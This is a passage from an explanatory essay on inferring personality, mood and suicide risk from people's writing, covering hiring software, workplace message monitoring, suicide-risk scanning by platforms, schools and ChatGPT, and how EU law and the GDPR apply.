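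Talenteria also pointed out that human recruiters can disagree about the same CV. It said it had since adopted newer models and more specific scoring criteria, and that recruiters could now override a score. It releases a new version about once a month, so the software an employer tests may change within months. Privacy International tested only two people's CVs, and Manatal described its AI features as a trial version. Even so, the tests show that an employer should submit the same CV several times before trusting a score.

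Letting recruiters override a score helps only if they are willing to do so. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* warns that AI scores with limited scientific validity may influence their decisions.

### Disability, second languages and culture

Grunenberg and colleagues mention spelling mistakes as a possible sign of low conscientiousness, but a dyslexic applicant may make more of them despite checking the text carefully. Someone with depression may write less cheerfully and get a lower score for extraversion, so a personality test could penalise them for an illness.

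The wording of a question can also affect how an applicant is rated. One of Privacy International's screening questions asked whether the applicant was willing to travel if required. The expected answer was "Yes", but the tester wrote "Potentially". An autistic applicant who takes questions literally might give the same answer, because their willingness depends on where and how often they would travel. MoveTheNeedle.news cites a study in which adapting interview questions improved the ratings of autistic candidates' answers, which suggests that the candidates couldn't show some of what they could do when answering the original questions.

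People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which software can misread. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly classed more than half of these essays as AI-written, but almost none of those by American schoolchildren. Personality software does a different job, but it relies on some of the same features of style.

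Culture affects how people describe their own work. One engineer writes "I led the project", and another, who did the same work, writes "we completed the project" because claiming the credit would seem rude. A model trained mostly on people like the first engineer might score the second as less dominant.

Grunenberg and colleagues describe two ways a model can be unfair to a group. It can score the group's members lower than other people with the same level of a trait, or it can predict the trait less accurately for them. Even a modest difference in scores has a large effect when few applicants get through. Suppose an employer interviews the top 20 percent, and the software lowers second-language writers' scores by 0.5 standard deviations. About 9 percent of those writers would get an interview, even though they were as suitable as everyone else.

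### Scoring a written exercise

Psychologists distinguish between signs and samples of performance. A high conscientiousness score is a sign that someone may handle complaints carefully, while a reply to an invented complaint is a sample of that work. Sackett and colleagues found that methods designed for a specific job, such as structured interviews and work samples, tend to predict performance better than general measures of personality or ability.

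Software can score such samples with some success. *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* reports that automated scores for interview answers had an average correlation of 0.24 with measures of job performance in five organisations. That is modest, but four times the 0.06 in the personality example.

Bronkhorst and Becker (2026) report much better results from a study of leadership exercises. In *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection*, they analysed the answers of about 15,000 leaders to simulated business problems. *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes the method. Applicants for leadership jobs at 283 companies each wrote about 2,200 words in response to some 20 scenarios on subjects such as finances, customers and staff. Software grouped words and ideas that tended to occur together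 into 38 themes. Psychologists interpreted these themes as competencies, such as "strategic thinking", and labelled examples to train a model to recognise them in new answers.

The researchers compared the model's scores with human assessors' scores in three new samples and found correlations from 0.63 to 0.73. The largest sample that Dolan describes, with 1,168 applicants from 52 organisations, had a correlation of 0.63. The model could therefore reproduce much of the assessors' judgement, but not closely enough for its scores to be interchangeable with theirs.

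The scores also correlated with real-world outcomes at 0.51 to 0.54, higher than Sackett's estimate for the best selection method. There are reasons to wait for a replication. One test sample had only 80 leaders, all from the same manufacturing company, and with so few people a correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.66. The study tested the scores against career progress, which depends on opportunities and connections as well as ability. Bronkhorst also works for Evalex, which sells assessments.

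Even so, this method avoids most of the problems with ordinary messages. Everyone answered the same questions and knew that someone would assess the answers. The applicants wrote about the kind of work they hoped to do, and the model scored their answers without first inferring a personality trait from them. By contrast, two employees' emails may differ because one deals with angry customers and the other books meeting rooms.

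Chatbots are now a serious threat to these exercises. Applicants wrote the answers in the leadership study between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Dhingra and Hasan note that job applicants increasingly use language models. If a chatbot writes the answers, a high score may reflect only the applicant's choice of chatbot. Employers can supervise the exercise, or allow chatbots and assess how well people use them, but either way they need to validate the scores again.

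To validate the scores properly, an employer should first identify the tasks that matter in the job. It then scores applicants' answers, hires without using the scores, and compares the scores with job performance about a year later. If it hired only the highest scorers, their scores would be so similar that the correlation would look weaker than it is. The people who rate performance should not see the original scores, because managers may rate someone more generously if they know that person scored well. The employer should also check whether the scores are equally accurate for disabled applicants and second-language writers.

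Telling applicants in advance lets them prepare, ask for adjustments such as extra time, or object. Rhea and colleagues write that job seekers rarely have a choice about automated screening and typically do not know when it happens. Newswav's *Job hunters sue popular AI hiring firm* describes a lawsuit alleging that the recruitment company Eightfold secretly assigned applicants match scores from 0 to 5 and gave them no way to dispute the scores.

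### What monitoring does to staff

Supporters of message analysis say it can detect problems before surveys do. Forrester's *AI Will Rewrite Employee Experience, And Deep Listening Shows How* argues that passive analysis produces "exponentially more insight than employee surveys", including early signs of burnout. Todi's *How AI Employee Engagement Platforms Detect Burnout Before Your Team Does*, a September 2026 article by a company that sells such software, says older methods fail because they rely on delayed self-reports. ESMT Berlin's *HR teams can (and should) use AI to predict employee burnout* makes a more cautious case for using data such as email records to decide which teams need help first.

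Companies could test these claims against the questionnaires researchers usually use to measure burnout, which ask about exhaustion, cynicism and how effective people feel at work. They could analyse employees' messages and give them a short questionnaire in the same month, then see which better predicted burnout six months later. Without such a comparison, the scores may be wrong even if they are updated constantly.

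Monitoring can also make people feel worse. In 2022, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar published a meta-analysis of electronic monitoring at work, covering 70 samples. Monitored workers were slightly less satisfied (r = -0.10) and slightly more stressed (r = 0.11), and monitoring had almost no relation to performance (r = -0.01). The studies covered many kinds of monitoring, such as recording calls or counting keystrokes. In another meta-analysis that year, Daniel Ravid and colleagues also found more stress and no gain in performance, but workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was open and less invasive.

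Emotion tracking may be harder to accept than a count of completed tasks, because it gives people a reason to hide how they feel. For a 2023 study, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers about software that infers emotions at work. The workers saw it as a deep invasion of privacy, and the researchers concluded that people might fake the expected emotions to protect themselves. The study was small, but a participant in Quan and colleagues' study also changed her wording because of an app's estimates.

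If staff change how they write because they are being scored, the tool becomes less accurate as more people learn about it. An exhausted employee adds "happy to help!" to a message, and the mood score rises. Staff move their complaints to private phones, where the employer cannot see them. A manager may then conclude that morale has improved, when staff have only stopped writing honestly at work.

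### Why an employee's agreement means little

Employers decide who gets promotions, pay rises and convenient shifts, so their requests are hard to refuse. Staff may agree to having their messages analysed because they fear that refusing will make them look difficult or unwell. Changing jobs to avoid the analysis is much harder than deleting an app. *On the Right to Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* raises the broader concern that managing people by algorithm gives employers even more information about their staff and power over them.

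Some companies have tried to make participation voluntary. HR Brew's *Burnout tech seeks to identify signs of workers' mental distress* (2022) described Autumn, a tool that connected to Slack and employees' calendars. Its 16 client organisations let each person decide whether to join. This is better than automatic enrolment, but it protects people only if managers cannot see who has declined. If 11 members of a team of 12 agree, the twelfth is easy to identify. Colleagues' messages may also describe the person who declined, as in "Sam seems really low this week".

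Consent would mean more if the employer had no part in the analysis. The employer could pay an outside provider for a private tool that shows the results only to the employee, and never learn who uses it. An employee could then stop at any time without explaining why to a manager.

### When to ask the team instead

Most employers that buy mood or burnout scores want to know whether a team has too much work, whether people are likely to leave and whether a recent change has gone badly. They can ask staff this directly in a short anonymous survey. The answers can also reveal the cause, such as unpredictable shifts, whereas a mood score would show only that messages had become more negative. Staff who take a survey know what they are disclosing and can skip a question.

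Surveys have weaknesses too. Overworked people may not reply, and staff who distrust management may not answer honestly even if the survey is anonymous. Asking a few questions each month instead of 60 once a year reduces the effort and the delay. An outside organisation can collect the answers and report only on groups large enough to protect individuals. If hardly anyone replies, staff may distrust management, and secretly reading their messages would make that worse.

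Text analysis can help employers understand comments in a staff survey. Software could sort 5,000 comments by subject and show that many concern a new shift system, and a person could then read a sample to check. Employees wrote those comments to tell their employer about work, and sorting them doesn't require inferring anything about an individual's mind. A survey is less suitable when someone has reported a specific problem, such as bullying. The employer should then speak to the people involved and read the messages relevant to the complaint, which doesn't require a mood score for anyone.

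## Is it acceptable to scan messages for suicide risk without asking?

Scanning messages without asking is easiest to defend when the writer only sees a helpline number or a question as a result. It is much harder to defend when the company calls a relative or the police, because many flags are false and the companies that make such calls have not published evidence that the calls save lives.

### The argument from rescue

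Many philosophers accept that a person who can prevent a death with little sacrifice has a duty to do so. Someone who walks past a drowning child, for example, should pull the child out without first asking permission. A company that already processes people's messages might seem to be in the same position. If it asked for consent first, it would miss anyone who refused or never saw the request. Facebook staff made a similar case in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (Gomes de Andrade, Pawson and colleagues, 2018), which describes the company as being in a "unique position" to connect people in distress with people who can support them.

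Some people confide only in a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. After her death, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) noted that a human therapist would have had to report that she was in danger.

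Defenders of intervention add that suicidal crises often pass and that many people in crisis are ambivalent about dying. A brief interference may therefore protect choices the person would later be glad to have.

The comparison with drowning has weaknesses, however. The passer-by can see the child struggling, whereas a scanner checks everyone's messages and often flags people who are not at risk. Data protection law sometimes allows health data to be used without consent when this is necessary to protect someone's life, but SCL's *Algorithms, Social Media and Mental Health* (2016) argues that wanting to help, before the person has identified any problem, does not meet that test. *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence* points out that suicides also differ in their motives and ethics. A terminally ill person discussing assisted dying might trigger the same alert as a teenager in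 a sudden crisis.

### How scanning could make people less safe

People may stop disclosing suicidal thoughts if they know that doing so could bring a stranger to their door. Friends who would have responded then don't find out, and the software has no disclosure to detect. Rottenberg's case supports both this worry and the argument for rescue. Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in The New York Times in 2025 that her daughter may have hidden her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared the consequences of revealing them.

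Monitoring may make people more guarded. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, 58 percent of students whose schools monitored them agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas online because of it. The survey did not cover suicidal thoughts specifically, and students' accounts of their own caution may not match their behaviour.

Whether scanning saves lives overall depends on how many people it reaches in time, how many it deters from disclosing suicidal thoughts, and how many it harms by triggering the wrong response. Nobody has measured all three for any of the systems below.

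### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, the British charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that alerted Twitter users who signed up when someone they followed might need support. The app searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for phrases such as "depressed", "help me" or "need someone to talk to", according to the digital rights group EDRi. It emailed any matching tweet to the subscriber with advice on offering support, and the subscriber decided whether to act. The app did not notify the people it monitored, who could avoid monitoring only by making their tweets private or messaging Samaritans to opt out.

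ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash* reported that Samaritans called its Twitter-monitoring app a "safety net" for calls for help that friends might otherwise miss. Samaritans also cites a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of tweets suggesting suicide risk and suicide rates. Using that association between group rates to judge the writer of one tweet would commit the ecological fallacy. The app also relied on a list of phrases, which was not enough to distinguish despair from a complaint about football.

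Many of the people the app was meant to protect objected to it. According to Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch*, it felt to many like surveillance and an invitation for strangers to interrupt conversations with uninformed advice. Others feared that bullies would sign up to learn when their targets were most vulnerable. One blogger, quoted in the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, valued Twitter for the support it provided and wanted such apps to obtain "full consent from the person being monitored".

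Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015. In its own account, Samaritans says people might have censored their tweets, which would have made Twitter less safe for those seeking support. The account doesn't include the number of alerts or false alarms, or any evidence on whether an alert ever helped anyone.

### Facebook's suicide-prevention system

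Facebook began using software to find suicidal posts in 2017. According to Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI*, engineers trained it on posts that friends and family had reported, and on the decisions of the staff who reviewed them. The software scores a new post by how closely it resembles past confirmed cases. It also scores the comments, since worried replies from friends can be a sign that the post is a real crisis and not a joke.

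Posts with high enough scores go to specially trained reviewers. The reviewers may send the writer information about where to find support or, if they think someone is in imminent danger, ask local emergency services to visit and check whether the person is safe. According to Meta's *Suicide prevention*, the technology now covers Instagram posts and live videos on both platforms.

Facebook reported over 100 wellness checks in the month before the November 2017 announcement and over 1,000 by September 2018. Two months later, MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018) gave a figure of 3,500 reports in a year, or about ten contacts with emergency services a day. These totals covered only cases the software found. They also excluded the EU, where Facebook did not use the system because of privacy laws, as Digital Trends reported. Users elsewhere apparently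 could not opt out.

Meta says that wellness checks have saved lives, and some probably have. But we can't tell how many from a count of visits, and the company has not published the number of visits that found nobody in danger or ended badly. In 2019 the biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous called for more transparency about the system's effects. A Facebook manager said of the company's approach, "We're not doctors, and we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis". That may fairly describe the software's purpose, but a police visit prompted by its score can still have medical consequences.

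### Monitoring pupils' accounts

Many American schools pay companies to monitor pupils' documents, messages, searches and browsing. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) examined the websites of all 14 such companies they could find. Ten said they used AI to flag activity automatically, but only six said they had people check the flags. An alert usually goes to school staff, who may talk to the pupil, ring the parents or ask the police to visit. Two companies said their own staff could respond to a crisis, including by contacting the police at their discretion.

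Twelve of the 14 companies monitored pupils around the clock, so a flag can arrive at night, when no counsellor is at work. *Your Kids Are Being Watched* (Jackson, 2026) reports that in Baltimore, alerts from the company GoGuardian reached school police on nights and weekends. O'Daffer and Bloss also note that pupils who have only a school laptop face more surveillance, because everything they do online goes through it.

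Some districts have released figures. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that software from another company, Gaggle, had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 alerts about homework. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. The figures do not include how many of those children were in danger or how they fared afterwards.

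The Lawrence alerts covered suicide and other dangers, such as violence and drugs, so they do not give a false alarm rate for suicide alone. Jackson cites the Electronic Frontier Foundation's finding that GoGuardian's false alarms outnumbered its accurate ones, but that finding also covers more than suicide alerts. One of the false alarms, for example, was for a Bible verse that contained the word "naked".

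A 2023 report by the research organisation RAND found little evidence that such software prevents youth suicide. School staff told RAND's researchers about pupils in imminent danger whom they believed they would have missed without it. Those accounts deserve weight, but staff rarely learn when a pupil stops writing to a friend because the school is reading the messages.

### Distress detection in ChatGPT

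Unlike the other three systems, a chatbot takes part in the conversation, so it can respond before any other person learns what the user wrote. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

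OpenAI has since added alerts to other people. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes the version for teenagers, which works only if a parent and teenager have linked their accounts. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification. The company accepts that some alerts will be false because it thinks this is better than staying silent. In August 2026 it extended the alerts to eating disorders.

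OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adult users nominate one adult to be alerted if the software detects a serious concern about self-harm. The nominee must accept within a week. If the software later detects such a concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Human reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, which says that self-harm came up and encourages them to check in but includes no transcript. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour.

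This design resembles an advance directive, in which people decide while well what others should do if they become ill. It avoids much of the consent problem because the user picks the contact and can remove them at any time. But it cannot help people who have nobody to name, and they may be among those most at risk. Parental alerts involve less choice because a teenager has to accept the link but may do so under pressure. The parent is also sometimes the reason for the distress.

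OpenAI contacts the police about imminent threats to other people. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes responding to self-harm with helplines, encouragement to seek emergency help, and alerts to parents. In 2025 the company said it was still working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager if it could not reach a parent.

### Two alerts in 450 prompts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested these protections for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and receives some of its money from makers of the products it evaluates. Its testers posed as teenagers and wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, but no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts that had weeks of sensitive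 conversations. After the new teen mode launched, ChatGPT also failed to suggest a crisis service in more than a quarter of cases that called for one.

In a test of ChatGPT's teen safety features, one set of 450 prompts triggered two alerts to the parent account, although psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take several hours, and that much of the testing may therefore have happened before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

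The figures do not mean that the system catches fewer than 1 percent of teenagers in danger, because a prompt can warrant a helpline number but not a call to a parent, and one alert may cover many messages. Still, a parent would reasonably expect an alert after an hour-long conversation about suicide. A family that relies on the system may wrongly take the lack of an alert to mean that their teenager is safe.

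The tests also could not measure false alarms among real families or what happened after an alert. OpenAI has estimated how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, but it has not published outcomes for the people whose parents or contacts it notified. Its other published results concern the chatbot's replies, such as its 2026 report that giving the model summaries of earlier warning signs improved its safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 percent.

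### Laws that require chatbots to respond

New York and California now require some chatbot operators to look for suicidal statements. New York's law has applied since November 2025 to AI companions, systems that simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol that includes such referrals and to publish its details.

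Both laws require the company only to show the user a message, not to tell a relative or the police. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many referrals they made. This will produce the first regular official counts, though they will not show how many people used the helpline or benefited from it.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that went much further. If a user explicitly talked about suicide or self-harm, a staff member would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A person would at least read the user's messages before calling anyone. But the draft would require companies to do what is optional for ChatGPT users, without evidence that such calls help.

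### From a helpline to a police visit

Serious suicide risk is much rarer than depression, so false alarms are an even bigger problem. Suppose software scans a million users, of whom 1,000 are at serious risk, with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. It flags 800 of the people at risk and 9,990 others, so its positive predictive value is about 7 percent. If human reviewers then dismiss 90 percent of the false alarms and keep 90 percent of the true ones, 720 people at risk and 999 others remain, and that value rises to 42 percent.

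Whether those odds are good enough depends on the response. Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of responding to a person at risk and C the harm of responding to someone who is not. Responding does more good than harm on average if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that:

p > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken helpline message does a hundredth as much harm as a well-timed one does good, p needs to be only about 1 percent, a threshold that even the unreviewed flags meet. The threshold rises to 50 percent for a police visit if a mistaken visit does as much harm as a justified one does good, and even the reviewed flags fall below that. These ratios are invented, but the order of the responses does not depend on their exact values.

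| Response | If the flag is wrong | If the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline | The user ignores a message | The user may contact trained help |
| Ask a question | The user corrects the mistake | The answer shows how urgent the danger is |
| Tell a relative or friend | Someone learns a private or false claim, and nobody can take it back | Someone who knows the person can visit and stay |
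| Call the police | Officers arrive at the home of someone who is safe | Help may arrive in time, or the visit may make things worse |

B should also measure a response's added benefit over the next gentler response, rather than over doing nothing. If asking someone a question would have led them to ring a friend, also sending the police adds little.

Some direct evidence supports the gentlest response. In a 2019 trial on Koko, an online peer-support service, Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock used software to find users who seemed to be in crisis. Those who received a short automated exchange about what might stop them from contacting a crisis service were 23 percent more likely than the comparison group to report having used one. The trial tested what happened after a flag, but it did not show that the exchange prevented suicides. A helpline message can still do harm if it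 replaces a real answer, because a person who has finally confided in someone may feel dismissed.

Asking directly is standard clinical practice. Tommy Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people asked about suicide. Asking also lets the person explain that a worrying message was a song lyric, a joke or part of a novel they are writing. In-Mind's *Diagnosed by AI* suggests that software could point out possible signs of mental illness to users themselves and leave the diagnosis to psychotherapists.

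Clinicians support contact with family and friends more readily when the person has chosen it. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, welcomed Trusted Contact because it helps people identify someone in advance "while preserving their choice and autonomy". Clinicians are more sceptical of risk scores. Since 2022, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has told them not to use risk assessment tools to predict suicide or to decide whom to offer treatment. If a psychiatrist with the patient in the room should not offer or withhold care because of a risk score, it would be odd to let a company send the police because of a score from someone's posts.

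Forced treatment can also harm people who need help. In a 2025 study of involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy compared patients who happened to see stricter or more lenient doctors. This let them estimate the effect on people whom only some doctors would have hospitalised. For this group, hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the following three months. The result does not apply to the clearest emergencies, but an uncertain flag is more likely to lead to a borderline case than to a clear one.

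Crisis lines can help people while rarely calling emergency services. The American 988 service says that fewer than 2 percent of its calls lead to emergency services being sent, because counsellors can usually help the caller by talking. Trans Lifeline, a crisis line run by and for transgender people, does not contact the police without the caller's agreement, because many of its callers fear the police.

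An emergency call can still be right without consent. If someone writes that they have already taken steps to end their life, delay could be fatal. A person who has read the conversation and cannot reach the writer has far better evidence than a classifier score. An ambulance crew or mental health team may be able to go instead of the police.

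## What do laws and providers' rules prohibit?

Few laws directly forbid inferring a person's mental health or personality from text. The EU bans workplace software that infers emotions from faces, voices or typing rhythm, but the ban probably does not cover inferences from what people write. Older laws on health data and disability give staff more protection, because they can apply to a conclusion such as "depressed" regardless of the evidence used to reach it.

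### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has forbidden companies to sell or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) restrict the ban to inferences from biometric data, although the article's wording alone seems to cover software that searches staff emails for anger. The Act defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Facial expressions, voice, heartbeat and the way someone types all qualify. The ban therefore covers software that infers stress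 from the rhythm of an employee's keystrokes, but not from the words typed.

The Commission's example of permitted text analysis is a system that infers emotions to define the tone of an article, a much milder use than scoring colleagues' private chats. But the same document excludes from the prohibition every system that infers emotions "not on the basis of biometric data", which would include software that reads staff messages.

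| What an employer might use | Does the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Cameras that detect unhappy shop staff | Yes |
| Software that infers anger from voices on a video call | Yes |
| Software that infers stress from typing rhythm | Yes |
| Software that infers anger from the words in a call's transcript | Probably not |
| A chatbot that infers sadness from emails | Probably not |

Employers cannot avoid the ban by calling biometric monitoring a health measure. The European Commission reads the medical exception narrowly and says that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain illegal. General monitoring of stress levels is also outside the exception. However, the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as images of faces, so it does not stop an employer from looking for signs of depression in the text of employees' messages.

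The reasons for the ban also apply to text. The Act's preamble lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as shortcomings of emotion inference. The studies of depression by Kelley and colleagues and Rai and colleagues showed that text models can have the same faults. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power at work, which is the same whether the employer analyses a voice or an email.

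A court could still read the ban more widely, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Lawmakers could have limited the ban to biometric data by using the Act's defined term "emotion recognition system", but they wrote "AI systems to infer emotions" in Article 5(1)(f) instead. The Commission answers that the ban should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, and the preamble mentions biometric data when it explains the harm. The Commission's reading seems stronger, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

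The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* identifies two further uncertainties. The first is whether the ban covers a product with another main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber that also infers emotions. The second is which definition of biometric data applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a narrower definition than the AI Act and counts only data that can identify a unique person. If a court applied that definition, the ban would also miss many voice and face systems.

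EU countries may protect workers more strongly than the AI Act does. In Germany, for example, works councils, which represent employees, already have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor staff.

### Does the AI Act ban personality scores?

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, and personality scoring in general is not one of them. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) incorrectly reported that the Act bans tools that infer personality traits and give people numerical scores.

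The EU AI Act's closest prohibition to a ban on inferring personality from text is Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, which applies whether or not the data are biometric. It covers systems that evaluate people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personality. The evaluation is illegal if it leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

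The ban might apply to a landlord who buys personality scores calculated from years of applicants' holiday posts and turns away anyone who seems disorganised, because the posts have nothing to do with renting a flat. It might also apply to an insurer in the EU that copied Admiral's plan to base discounts on Facebook posts. An employer that scores applicants' written answers to questions about the job is less likely to breach the ban, because it uses the data in the context they came from.

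### Duties for hiring and staff-management tools

The AI Act classes many workplace tools as "high-risk", so companies may sell and use them only if they meet extra requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the relevant categories broadly, to cover software that ranks applicants, allocates tasks by personality, or monitors and evaluates how staff behave, including how they interact with colleagues.

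Here it doesn't matter whether the data are biometric. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that scores applicants' written or spoken answers on "linguistic and substantive criteria" to decide whom to interview. The leadership exercises that Bronkhorst and Becker studied would fit that description, as would Crystal's or Humantic AI's software if its maker offered it for choosing between candidates.

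A high-risk tool stays high-risk even if a human reviews its output. The Act exempts some tools that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as scheduling interviews, but never systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance, health or reliability. A tool that helps workers do their jobs and sends its feedback only to them can fall outside the high-risk class.

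Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, document how each system works and allow for human oversight. They must also state each system's accuracy, but the Act sets no minimum. Employers must monitor the system, tell workers and their representatives before using it and, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*, keep its logs for at least six months. These duties would give a buyer or a works council much of the information that vendors now leave out, but a weak personality test could still meet them.

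None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, though The Brussels Times still gave the old date at the end of August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards, only one of which had been published when the timeline was updated in October 2026.

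The wait could be much longer for existing products. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 becomes subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private employer could therefore still be using an old personality tool in 2030 without being subject to any of these duties.

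### When an inference becomes health data

The AI Act does not replace the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using special category data, including data about mental health, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Three rulings by the EU's Court of Justice suggest that this prohibition covers health information that is only inferred.

In 2022 the Court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some officials to declare their private interests, which the authorities then published online (case C-184/20). The declarations named the official's spouse or partner, so readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing the name counted as using special category data, even though a name on its own is not sensitive.

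In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on Meta's collection of data about people's visits to other websites and apps, some of which dealt with sensitive subjects (C-252/21). It held that the GDPR's Article 9 prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. An employer therefore cannot avoid Article 9 by arguing that a tool wrongly flagged someone as depressed.

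In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon (C-21/23). A customer may buy medicine for someone else, so an order does not prove that the customer is ill. The Court still treated the order details as health data, because it required only a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer. Most text models also produce probabilities, so their inferences about mental health may count as health data too.

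The Court has not yet ruled on software that infers depression from ordinary messages, and it has not said where the limit of health data lies. If anything that might reveal an illness counted, nearly every email archive would qualify. A "sad" label on one message probably does not count as health data. A record that someone has seemed low for six weeks comes closer, and a deliberate estimate of whether a named employee is depressed almost certainly counts.

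A personality score is usually ordinary personal data, so Article 9 does not apply. The GDPR still requires a legal basis, a clear purpose and reasonable accuracy. The Court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data (C-434/16), and the same reasoning should cover a conscientiousness score. The person scored can ask for a copy of the score and dispute it.

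In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority applied these ordinary rules to Budapest Bank, finding that it had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded customer calls. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data but still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The authority also stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to the bank. The case involved voices, but the objection would apply equally to a bank that scored its employees' emails for emotion.

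### Consent and automated decisions under the GDPR

Explicit consent is one exception to Article 9, but employers can rarely rely on it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, accepts employees' consent only in exceptional cases where refusing has no bad consequences for them.

Other exceptions are also narrow. An occupational health doctor may assess whether someone is fit for work, under a duty of secrecy, but this exception doesn't cover a manager using a chatbot. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public". In the Meta case, the Court required a clear choice to make the information available to the general public. Someone who posts "I have depression" on an open account has probably made the diagnosis public, but someone who posts about bad nights and hospital visits has published only those facts.

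Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, such as rejection for a job. Companies can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents, and stricter limits apply to decisions that rely on health data. The article may still apply if a company adds a person who always follows the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on it. If a recruiter rejects everyone below a software company's cut-off, the software company's scoring could also count as an automated decision.

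Employers must also assess the risks before starting any data processing likely to threaten people's rights. According to an ethics note for EU-funded researchers, such assessments pay little attention to rights other than data protection (described in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). An assessment of a mood-scoring tool might therefore cover encryption thoroughly but barely mention discrimination against people with depression.

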